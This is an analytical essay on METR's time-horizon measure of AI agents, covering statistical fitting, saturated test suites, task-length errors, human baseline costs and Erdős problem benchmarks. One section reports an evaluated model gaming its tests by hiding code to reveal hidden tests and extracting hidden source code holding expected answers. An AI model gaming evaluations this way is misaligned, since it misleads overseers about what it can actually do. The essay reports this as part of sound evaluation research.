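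They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Unlike the infinity argument, this evidence for superexponential growth comes from observed progress and points to a cause, but it is one estimate for one company. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025 and depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models. With only the public models, one could argue for a single step up instead of continuing acceleration. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance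 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Other data suggest that AI's ability to do real work is growing more slowly. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research tasks are far messier than benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work grew much more slowly than either the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, and the gap is widening. These figures don't directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. Research can speed up while the longest task an agent reliably finishes alone grows slowly, for instance if researchers hand over many more short tasks. Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so Naam uses little of its data, and outsiders can't yet check whether horizons on its internal work have grown along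 with the pace of its research.

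## What an estimate shows when an agent outruns the test tasks

METR can locate an agent's 50% horizon only if the test suite contains both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. If an agent succeeds at nearly everything, its results show that the horizon is long but not how long. In 2026 the best agents came close to this point on TH1.1.

### How failures fix the estimate

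Suppose an agent attempts 20 different tasks that each take people 10 hours. With METR's logistic formula and a slope of β = 1, the predicted success rate is h/(h + 10), where h is the agent's horizon in hours. The best-fitting h is 10 times the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

| Failures out of 20 | Success rate | Best-fitting 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10 hours |
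| 5 | 75% | 30 hours |
| 2 | 90% | 90 hours |
| 1 | 95% | 190 hours |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

Going from ten failures to five adds 20 hours to the estimate, while going from two to one adds 100. With no failures, every increase in h slightly improves the fit, so the fitted value increases without limit.

An agent with a finite horizon can easily complete every test task. If its true horizon is 200 hours, it completes each 10-hour task about 95% of the time, so it has a 38% chance of completing all 20. If it does, its estimated horizon is a statistical infinity, which comes from a lack of hard tasks and would disappear if METR added some. An agent with an unbounded horizon would still succeed more than 50% of the time however long the added tasks were.

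A perfect record on the 20 tasks still supports a lower limit on an agent's horizon, but the limit depends on the slope, β. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of less than about 62 hours would have under a 5% chance of completing all 20. With a very steep slope of β = 10, an agent with a horizon of only 15 hours would complete them all about 70% of the time.

A finite estimate doesn't rule out an unbounded horizon either, as the earlier example of an agent that levels off at 60% showed.

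### Regularisation and the March correction

Statisticians often stop estimates from running off by regularisation, which means subtracting a penalty that grows as the fitted numbers become more extreme. METR's calculation included a penalty until 3 March 2026, but it did not restrain long horizons. As METR explained afterwards, the program chose h and β to maximise

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve predicts the agent's record, and C, which was 10, sets how much weight the record gets relative to the penalty. The penalty applied only to the slope, so it made every curve flatter. It could not have prevented a statistical infinity, because for an agent that never fails, a flat curve at 100% fits perfectly, has no penalty and never crosses 50%.

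For strong agents, the penalty lengthened the horizon. Flattening a curve rotates it roughly around the middle of the data, so a strong agent's curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) hours, which is 5.7 hours at β = 0.8 and 6.3 hours on a flatter curve with β = 0.75. A weak agent's curve is already below 50% in the middle of the data, so flattening it shortened the horizon.

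METR called the penalty a modelling mistake and raised C to 100,000, which practically removes the penalty. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine, an AI news site, had reported about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to almost 98 hours. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours.

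### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

According to Metavert's online reference page *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents could do almost all of the tasks.

When an agent saturates METR's tasks, the confidence interval widens, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the scores of leading models instead bunched up just below the maximum. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. Samples that contain few of the tasks the agent failed give very long horizons. As a result, the upper end of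 Opus 4.6's interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR moved to TH1.1 in January, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But changing the tasks also changes the estimate. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, mostly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs.

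About 15% of the tasks are public, and a company could have trained its model on them. When METR left these out, most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from four machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs on these problems, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems like these.

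The human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human baselines are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the experts' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore more likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers on a test are likely to have had some luck. This makes the horizons of strong agents too long. Leaving out failed human attempts makes task lengths too short, which partly cancels this error, but nobody knows by how much.

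To estimate the effect of the errors in the task lengths, METR added more errors, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend back to zero error. With its standard curve, this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. A Weibull curve gave 6 hours 49 minutes and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave 7 hours 51 minutes, so the choice of curve mattered less after the correction. Without the public tasks, all the corrected figures were between 5 and 6 hours. METR warns against relying on these numbers, because adding errors about as large as the existing ones sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

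Most of METR's alternative curves also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Nearly all the results stayed inside the published confidence intervals. So "about 12 hours" is a reasonable summary of the result from METR's standard method, but it is closer to the top of the range that other defensible choices would give.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

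On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with its warning about estimates above 16 hours. METR gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert quotes METR as describing this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

"At least" is not a strict minimum here, since the interval starts at 8.5 hours. The upper end of 55 hours relies on the logistic formula still holding at nearly twice the length of the longest task. METR's random samples are drawn only from its existing tasks, so they cannot show how Mythos Preview would do on a 50-hour task.

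OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, is a more extreme case. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts.

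| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is almost six working years, so the remaining data set almost no upper limit on the estimate. The estimate of more than 270 hours is high for a similar reason, because counting the cheating attempts as successes removes failures that had kept the curve down.

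A cheating attempt does not show whether the agent could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure underestimates the agent if it could have. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for finding a bug rather than for doing the task. An agent may be most likely to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise solve, so discarding cheating attempts could remove evidence of its limits.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. The horizon was supposed to inform such judgements, but here METR had to use other evidence to decide what the horizon could be. METR has since added much longer tasks in its November update.

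### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Longer test tasks would make the horizon easier to locate. Even then, each doubling of task length might not be an equal step in difficulty, although METR's logarithmic chart gives every doubling the same space.

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, questions how much converting scores into hours adds. It reproduces the steady upward trend from each model's overall score and the task lengths, without using which tasks the model solved. A commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had solved about 66%, 70% and 75% of the tasks. The nine-point difference between o3 and Opus 4.5 corresponded to roughly a threefold increase in the horizon, and the commenter doubted that Opus 4.5 was three times as capable.

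A METR employee replied that the exponential trend appears with many curves, so the logistic formula doesn't create it. He said the trend arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time while models' overall scores rise at a steady rate. But this means converting scores into time horizons is informative only if the logarithm of human time rises in step with difficulty.

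Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October, using METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, which was developed for exams and estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is the same for every AI. The difficulty of a task has three parts:

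θ = f(log₂ t) + (effect of the task's family) + (the task's own deviation)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let it take any shape that fit the data, as long as it never decreased. If f is a straight line and the other two parts are zero, their model becomes METR's formula with a common slope. The model also allows an AI's repeated runs on one task to agree more often than independent runs would.

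To check the fit, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their model, in which difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, although the advantage was too small to establish for most individual AIs. The two versions give nearly the same success curves for the strongest AIs, so the reanalysis doesn't overturn METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

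When an AI's success rate barely changes with task length, its horizon is hard to estimate and hard to interpret. Suppose the success rate falls from 52% on 2-minute tasks to 48% on 30-minute tasks, which puts the 50% horizon at about 8 minutes. A successor that does only two percentage points better on every task has a horizon of 30 minutes, almost four times as long. Where the success rate falls steeply with task length, an AI could improve a great deal while its horizon barely moved.

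METR's straight-line method would not reveal a second flat stretch among longer tasks. The forecasters who argued over AI 2027 were in effect arguing about the shape of f for long tasks. The claim that year-long tasks need few skills beyond those for week-long ones implies f is nearly flat there, while titotal's objection implies it is steep. Results on tasks of a week or more could help settle this even if no AI's success rate fell to exactly 50%, because f depends on how all the AIs do on all the tasks.

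The reanalysis is more favourable to METR's chart as a record of general progress. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores α instead of horizons, rescaled to fit on the same chart. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's points may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading. The scores matched so closely because the flat stretch covers only a small part of the suite, so the match might not hold if longer tasks had a large flat stretch.

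### When length does not predict success

In some kinds of work, task length may not predict an AI's success at all. SWE-Lancer is OpenAI's set of paid freelance software jobs, and a job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa reports that OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and says he still doesn't know why.

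One possible explanation is that price is a poor measure of time, since it may also reflect urgency or how badly the client needs the work. If price does track time, the 50% horizon has little meaning on these jobs. A model that succeeds on 40% of them at every price has no 50% horizon. If its success rate rose to 55% at every price, its horizon on these jobs would become infinite, although it would still fail on almost half of them.

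Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results for other kinds of tasks. METR found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them, and another group found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. The link is strong overall on METR's software tasks, which is why the horizon works as well as it does there.

### Higher success rates

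Some people concluded in May that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that this was true only at the arbitrary 50% success level. He argued that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% and even more at 95%, and that a 50% standard doesn't address reliability, which he considers generative AI's main weakness.

Marcus is right about the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6's was about 1 hour 10 minutes, so it could grow almost 14-fold before reaching 16 hours. But the 80% horizon depends heavily on very short tasks. When METR experimentally removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, even though its results on hour-long tasks were unchanged. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but says the suite has too few tasks to support one.

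Researchers also disagree about whether the 80% figures are too long or too short. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that they are about ten times too long because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies between tasks. But METR's alternative curves and its correction for errors in task length mostly made the figures longer.

The test suite has headroom at 95% or 99% success, but it can't measure horizons there. Opus 4.6's two published horizons imply a slope of about 0.6, and with that slope the formula gives a 95% horizon of about 5 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. These figures depend on rare failures at very easy tasks, where the logistic curve fits worst. METR adds that measuring them would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time reliably.

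Kwa estimates that about 300 varied tasks are needed in each band of lengths. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about 3 of 300 tasks, and one that succeeds 98% of the time would fail about 6. Chance alone would change these counts by about two, so even 300 tasks would only roughly distinguish the two agents. TH1.1 has fewer than 300 tasks across all lengths.

Faulty tasks also make high-reliability horizons hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks at every length are broken, even a perfect agent scores 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero. According to Lee, around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and no model can score much above 93% without cheating. A few faulty tasks hardly affect a 50% horizon, but they can determine a 99% horizon.

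Requiring a higher success rate also changes the comparison with people. On METR's fitted curve, its contractors succeeded on 74% of 15-minute tasks. An agent with a 95% horizon of 15 minutes would therefore be far more reliable than they were on tasks of that length, and its remaining failures would be little evidence of whether it had reached human level.

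## Finding and timing tasks that take weeks, months or years

Testing an agent with a horizon of weeks requires tasks that take people weeks or longer, and METR sets a task's length by timing people doing it. The 800 or so baselines in the 2025 study took about three hours each on average. One attempt at a one-month task would take 167 hours, about as long as fifty of those baselines. METR noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

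### The cost of timing people

Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at each of just 20 one-month (167-hour) tasks. If every attempt succeeded, they would take 20 × 3 × 167 = 10,020 hours, about four times the 2,529 hours in the entire 2025 study. But only about half of the attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. At that rate, METR would need about 117 attempts, or nearly 20,000 hours if the failed attempts also lasted a month.

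If people are paid $100 an hour, 20,000 hours would cost $2 million, which an organisation could raise. Time is a harder limit than money, because although sixty people can work at the same time, nobody can finish a one-year task in much less than a year, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The last column of the table assumes this continues.

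| Task length | 20 tasks, three successes each, nobody fails | The same, if about half of attempts fail | Growth in AI horizons during one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 480 hours | 940 hours | almost none |
| 1 month | 10,020 hours | 19,500 hours | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 120,000 hours | 235,000 hours | 10-fold |
| 3 years | 361,000 hours | 704,000 hours | 1,000-fold |

Thomas Kwa writes in his note for METR that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. If the best models now have horizons of about 40 hours, METR would have to start making tasks of 400 to 4,000 hours today. A person would need two working years to do the longest, and would finish at about the time models' horizons reached that length.

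Writing the tasks takes time, and so does collecting human baselines for them. METR spent several researcher-years just collecting the baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that set is still incomplete. Kwa calls both building and timing tasks "super expensive" and says the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result.

People also quit. Contractors have abandoned tasks of only a few hours, and over a year some will change jobs, fall ill or lose interest. Quitting wastes money and also makes tasks look shorter than they are, because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts and slow workers have more time in which to quit. Suppose half of the people able to do a task would need 30 weeks and the other half 70, and everyone has a 3% chance of quitting each week. About 40% of the fast workers finish, but only 12% of the slow ones. The geometric mean completion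 time would be 46 weeks if everyone finished, but it is 36 weeks among those who do.

The standard remedy is survival analysis, which treats the time spent on an unfinished attempt as a lower limit on the time that person needed. The usual methods assume that quitting is unrelated to how much longer the person would have needed. But people who are stuck are more likely to give up than people who are nearly done, so survival analysis would still underestimate how long long tasks take, though by less.

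### Why few long projects qualify

To be usable for METR's scale, a year-long project must count as one coherent task, make sense to a stranger who has only the instructions, and have a standard of success that someone can write down before the work starts. Most work that takes months also involves other people. Lee adds that in real workplaces, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change as people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

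Finished projects could provide long tasks without paying someone to do the work again, but the records of how long they took are often poor. If a company knows that one engineer spent seven months on a billing system, it has only a single timing, from someone who knew the company, and often nobody separated the hours on the project from the engineer's other work. If the project is public, the solution may also be in the training data of the model that METR wants to test.

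Scoring also limits which tasks can be used. METR's suites have relied on programs for scoring, and Kwa points out that a developer can turn anything a program can grade into a training environment. AI companies train their models heavily in such environments. Kwa concludes that avoiding overestimates altogether would require METR to build more realistic settings than the companies do, which is hard.

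MirrorCode, a set of long coding tasks that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, had these difficulties. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. But the tasks were less representative than the ones METR already had, and models had partly saturated the set before it was finished. Reproducing an existing program is an easy task to score, for the same reason that Bun's tests made the port to Rust easy to check, but most projects that take people weeks have no original to copy.

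### Estimates in place of measurements

When researchers can't time people on a task, they usually ask an expert how long it would take. METR already does this for most of its long tasks. When METR moved to TH1.1, it more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but the number of those tasks with timed human attempts fell from six to five. It also revised the human time for 26 tasks that it kept from the old suite.

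An expert's guess at how long a task takes is a good substitute for timing a person on it. METR's 80% error range is a factor of four for guesses and about three for single baselines. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, taking the geometric mean of n estimates raises the factor to the power 1/√n. For a one-month task, this gives the following.

| Source of the length | 80% of results fall within a factor of | Working time |
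|---|---|---|
| One guess | 4 | perhaps an hour |
| One timed attempt | 3 | 167 hours |
| Three independent guesses | 2.2 | perhaps three hours |
| Three timed attempts | 1.9 | 501 hours |

Three people working for a month each would narrow the range only slightly more than three experts thinking for an hour each. Averaging over tasks also helps. With one independent guess for each of 20 tasks, the estimate of the typical length would be within a factor of about 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

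Averaging several experts' estimates doesn't reduce an error they all share. People tend to underestimate how long projects will take, and three experts who all forget the time lost to a badly documented library will give similar estimates that are all too low. METR's factor of four also describes guesses about its current tasks, nearly all of which take less than 16 hours. An expert who has done many eight-hour jobs can compare a new one with them, but few people have done enough one-year projects of the same kind to do that.

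METR could reduce the error in experts' guesses by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks and using the results to correct the guesses for the rest. If the timed tasks took people 1.5 times as long as the experts expected, METR could multiply the other guesses by 1.5. If the errors of guesses and attempts are independent, five timed attempts would make this correction accurate to within a factor of about 2.2 in 80% of cases, and twenty would make it accurate to within a factor of 1.5. Researchers are also trying to calibrate AI judges to estimate task lengths, which would need the same timed sample.

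### How errors in task length affect the trend

An error in the estimated task lengths changes the doubling time only if it is proportionally different for short and long tasks. If every task takes c times as long as METR estimates, every agent's horizon is also c times as long. On a logarithmic chart, every point moves up by the same distance, so the doubling time stays the same.

ErnestScribbler tested this by reanalyzing METR's data. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may be based on two or three successful attempts or a rough estimate. ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty when estimating the horizons and the trend. The confidence intervals on horizons became only 14% wider, and the doubling time barely changed.

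Individual horizons moved much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into one of 51 to 59 hours. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, so the same 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92. METR's own estimate that 80% of baselines fall within a factor of three implies a similar spread, with a standard deviation of about 2.4-fold.

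These errors matter less for forecasting when AI will reach a given task length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at 3.6 months each, and the correction for failed attempts changes the forecast by one to two months. A forecaster who trusts the doubling time can therefore tolerate large errors in task length that would mislead an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a two-week job.

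The analysis is a forum post that was not peer reviewed, and the analyst disclosed that AI wrote practically all the code. However, the code is public, and the main result agrees with what METR found. Kwa reports that adding independent noise to the baseline times had minimal effect on the original results. He argues that even an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time little, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks take twice as long as METR estimates and the estimates for the shortest are right, the span is 14.3 doublings, and the true doubling time is about 7% shorter.

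ErnestScribbler suggests that the strongest contractors may have worked on the hardest tasks, a bias that the public data can't rule out, and has asked METR for the data to test it. If the strongest contractors did, the hardest tasks would take the people who set the lengths of the easier ones more time than was recorded. The true horizons of strong agents would then be longer, and would have grown faster, than the chart shows.

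Kwa's argument is also stronger for the long-run trend than for the recent one, because a twofold error in task lengths matters little over 13 doublings but a great deal over two or three. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

### METR's November 2026 update

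In their 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update includes TH2, a set of tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. According to Newsroom America, the additions also include more open-ended tasks, and some that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research.

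Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. That is around 40 hours, and METR did not trust its TH1.1 estimates beyond 16 hours. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between METR's TH1.1 estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

A rough check with two models is consistent with this. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was about 12 hours. Going from there to 40 hours for Astra in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But the trend now depends heavily on estimated task lengths. If the long tasks really take people twice as long as METR estimated, Astra's horizon is 80 hours and the doubling time is 2.6 months. If they take half as long, its horizon is 20 hours and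 the doubling time is nine and a half months.

The selection of tasks can change the trend too, even when the lengths are right. When METR moved from the original suite to TH1.1, it added 73 tasks and removed 15. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and called this natural when a team updates its tasks without rigid selection criteria. TH2 changes the suite more, because it adds longer work and more open-ended work at the same time. A slowdown after such a change could mean that AI progress had slowed, or only that the new tasks suit models less well. If the new tasks suit models better, progress could seem faster than it is.

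Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading horizons alongside a plot of how task difficulty for AI rises with the time humans need, especially when longer tasks are added to a benchmark. For TH2, such a plot could show whether week-long tasks are much harder for AI than day-long ones.

### Work that only people can judge

METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful. According to Newsroom America, METR rated models from a year ago "clearly below the bar" on this task, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". In Faisal's harsher summary, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts may differ because a design can barely pass and still not be one a researcher would want to use.

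Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. One difficulty is that fast feedback is scarce, which makes models harder to test as well as to train. A researcher may not learn for months whether an evaluation measured anything worth knowing, so people testing the models must either wait that long or rely on opinion.

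Opinions differ, and this distorts horizons in a particular way. Suppose a panel reaches the wrong verdict on 10% of outputs, as often passing bad work as failing good work. An agent with a true success rate p then has a measured rate of

0.1 + 0.8p

A horizon for work that people grade is most trustworthy at the 50% level. If a panel misgrades 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time still scores 50%, so the 50% horizon doesn't change. But to score 80%, an agent has to succeed 87.5% of the time. On METR's logistic curve with β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 87.5% of the time only on tasks of under six hours. If the panel misgraded more than 20% of outputs, no agent could score 80%, so there would be no 80% horizon to measure.

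Judges who can't tell a good research plan from a plausible one will mostly err by passing bad plans, which lengthens the measured horizon. An expert may also need days to assess what an agent presents as a year's work. At two days per output, six runs on each of 20 tasks take 240 working days to grade, or about a year of an expert's time for every new model.

### What a three-year horizon would mean

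Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an agent can replace a person who gets feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no help. METR's data can't show which is right.

One agent could have very different horizons under the two readings. Suppose that in each month's worth of work it has a 5% chance of making a mistake that would ruin the project if uncorrected. Working alone, it completes a three-year project 16% of the time (0.95^36), and its 50% horizon is 13.5 months. If a manager catches four out of five of these mistakes in time, the monthly risk falls to 1%, the agent completes the project 70% of the time, and its 50% horizon rises to 69 months, or nearly six years.

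Whether people work with or without a manager hardly matters for the comparison on tasks of a few hours, because METR's contractors worked without one, as the agents did. But few people work alone for three years. A doctoral student has a supervisor, and a novelist has an editor. If METR timed people who had no such help, many would fail, and the times of those who succeeded would reflect conditions under which almost nobody does such projects. If the people had managers, the agents would need them too for the comparison to be fair.

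It is unclear what the same level of feedback would be for an agent that works much faster than a person. A person who meets with a manager weekly for three years has about 150 meetings. An agent that did the same work in two weeks would have two meetings if they stayed weekly, or more than ten a day if it had one for each week of work the person would have done. Sumner supervised the Bun port throughout, so it is evidence only about a horizon that includes a manager's help.

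Giving feedback can also mean doing some of the work. A manager who explains how to fix a slow design, rather than just saying that it is too slow, has done part of the design. An agent that needed 1,000 hours of such help on a 6,000-hour project would still have saved a great deal of labour, but a success curve records only whether the run succeeded or failed, not how much help the agent received.

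If five people work on a project for three years, each contributes about 6,000 hours, but the result depends on all of them. If an agent took one of the five places, its success or failure would be partly due to the other four. The natural test would compare teams with the agent to teams without it. Suppose projects succeed 60% of the time with a person in the role and 55% with the agent. Detecting that difference reliably would take around 1,500 projects with the agent and 1,500 without, each lasting up to three years. These would have to be separate projects, because nobody can rerun a company's product launch from the same starting point, as METR can with an eight-hour task.

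The 2025 paper acknowledges that none of its tasks involve other autonomous agents, and that coordinating or competing with them would probably make tasks harder. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives this as one of several reasons why the tasks are too unrealistic to show whether AI could replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The graph's defenders can reply that METR itself lists these differences from real work, and that its chart records progress on one kind of work. That reply is fair for horizons of a few hours, since people do some tasks of that length alone, but it is weaker for a three-year horizon, because people do so little three-year work alone.

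Figures from inside AI companies give some idea of the gap between self-contained tasks and work in an organisation. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments. Estimates on METR's scale for current models are 41 and 33 times as long.

Collaboration accounts for only part of this gap. If the companies estimated times for their own staff, the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would alone shrink the gap to about two- to eightfold. The rest could come from collaboration, unclear goals or errors in the estimated lengths, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The figures also don't cover tasks as long as those in Kwa's question, since OpenAI's longest published category is four to eight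 hours.

Testers could make the three-year question answerable by deciding in advance what help is available. Each task might include a manager simulated by a language model, which answers questions and reviews progress at set points. The agent and the human contractors would get the same manager, and METR could report one horizon with the manager and another without. Simulated colleagues already exist in test environments such as the mock software company where an agent failed to reach the colleague it needed. They can answer at any hour and at any speed, which avoids calendar delays. But a simulated manager has only the information its designers wrote down. A real manager can hear that a customer has changed its mind, or notice in the second year that the project is no longer worth finishing.

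## Tasks no person has completed, and measures that do without human time

In 2026, AI agents did some work that no person had ever finished. METR cannot place this work on its scale, because it sets a task's length by averaging the times of people who succeeded.

Without a human baseline, there is also less evidence that the task itself is sound. A contractor who finishes one of METR's tasks shows that the task is possible and that the scoring program accepts a correct answer. Nobody can show either in advance for an unsolved problem. In July, Epoch AI (2026) removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems, its set of unsolved maths problems with answers that a program can check, because the programs for those two would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

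### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website. In August 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of the open problems into a test for AI. Bloom picked those he found most difficult and interesting, and included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

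An agent has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It may prove or disprove the conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a task it can complete. In Open Problems, however, Epoch AI thinks that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. The Lean format therefore restores the check on the task, but it doesn't show how long the task would take a person.

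Each agent gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied software, and it solved five problems across all of them.

| Problem | What it asks | Attempts that succeeded | Astra's working time | Cost |
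|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small the largest number can be in a set whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether a network can be almost two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours | $154 to $249 |
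| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | 20 hours | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the number of links can grow in networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | 41 hours | $617 |

Most of the other 63 conjectures were attempted two to five times each without success. But people and AI systems elsewhere have also been working on them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running page, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of these came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

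Astra's working times can't be used as task lengths, because METR's scale measures human time. To place these problems on that scale, someone would need a substitute for the time a person would have taken.

### Three substitutes for a human time

The easiest figure to find is the number of years a problem stood open. Erdős and Vera Sós posed problem 548 in 1962, so it was 64 years old when Astra proved it, or about 128,000 working hours. But nobody worked on it continuously, and the figure would be the same if nobody had worked on it at all. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and forgotten until his website popularised them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Obscure problems gain a year of "length" every year, just as famous ones do, even though new mathematics may be making them easier.

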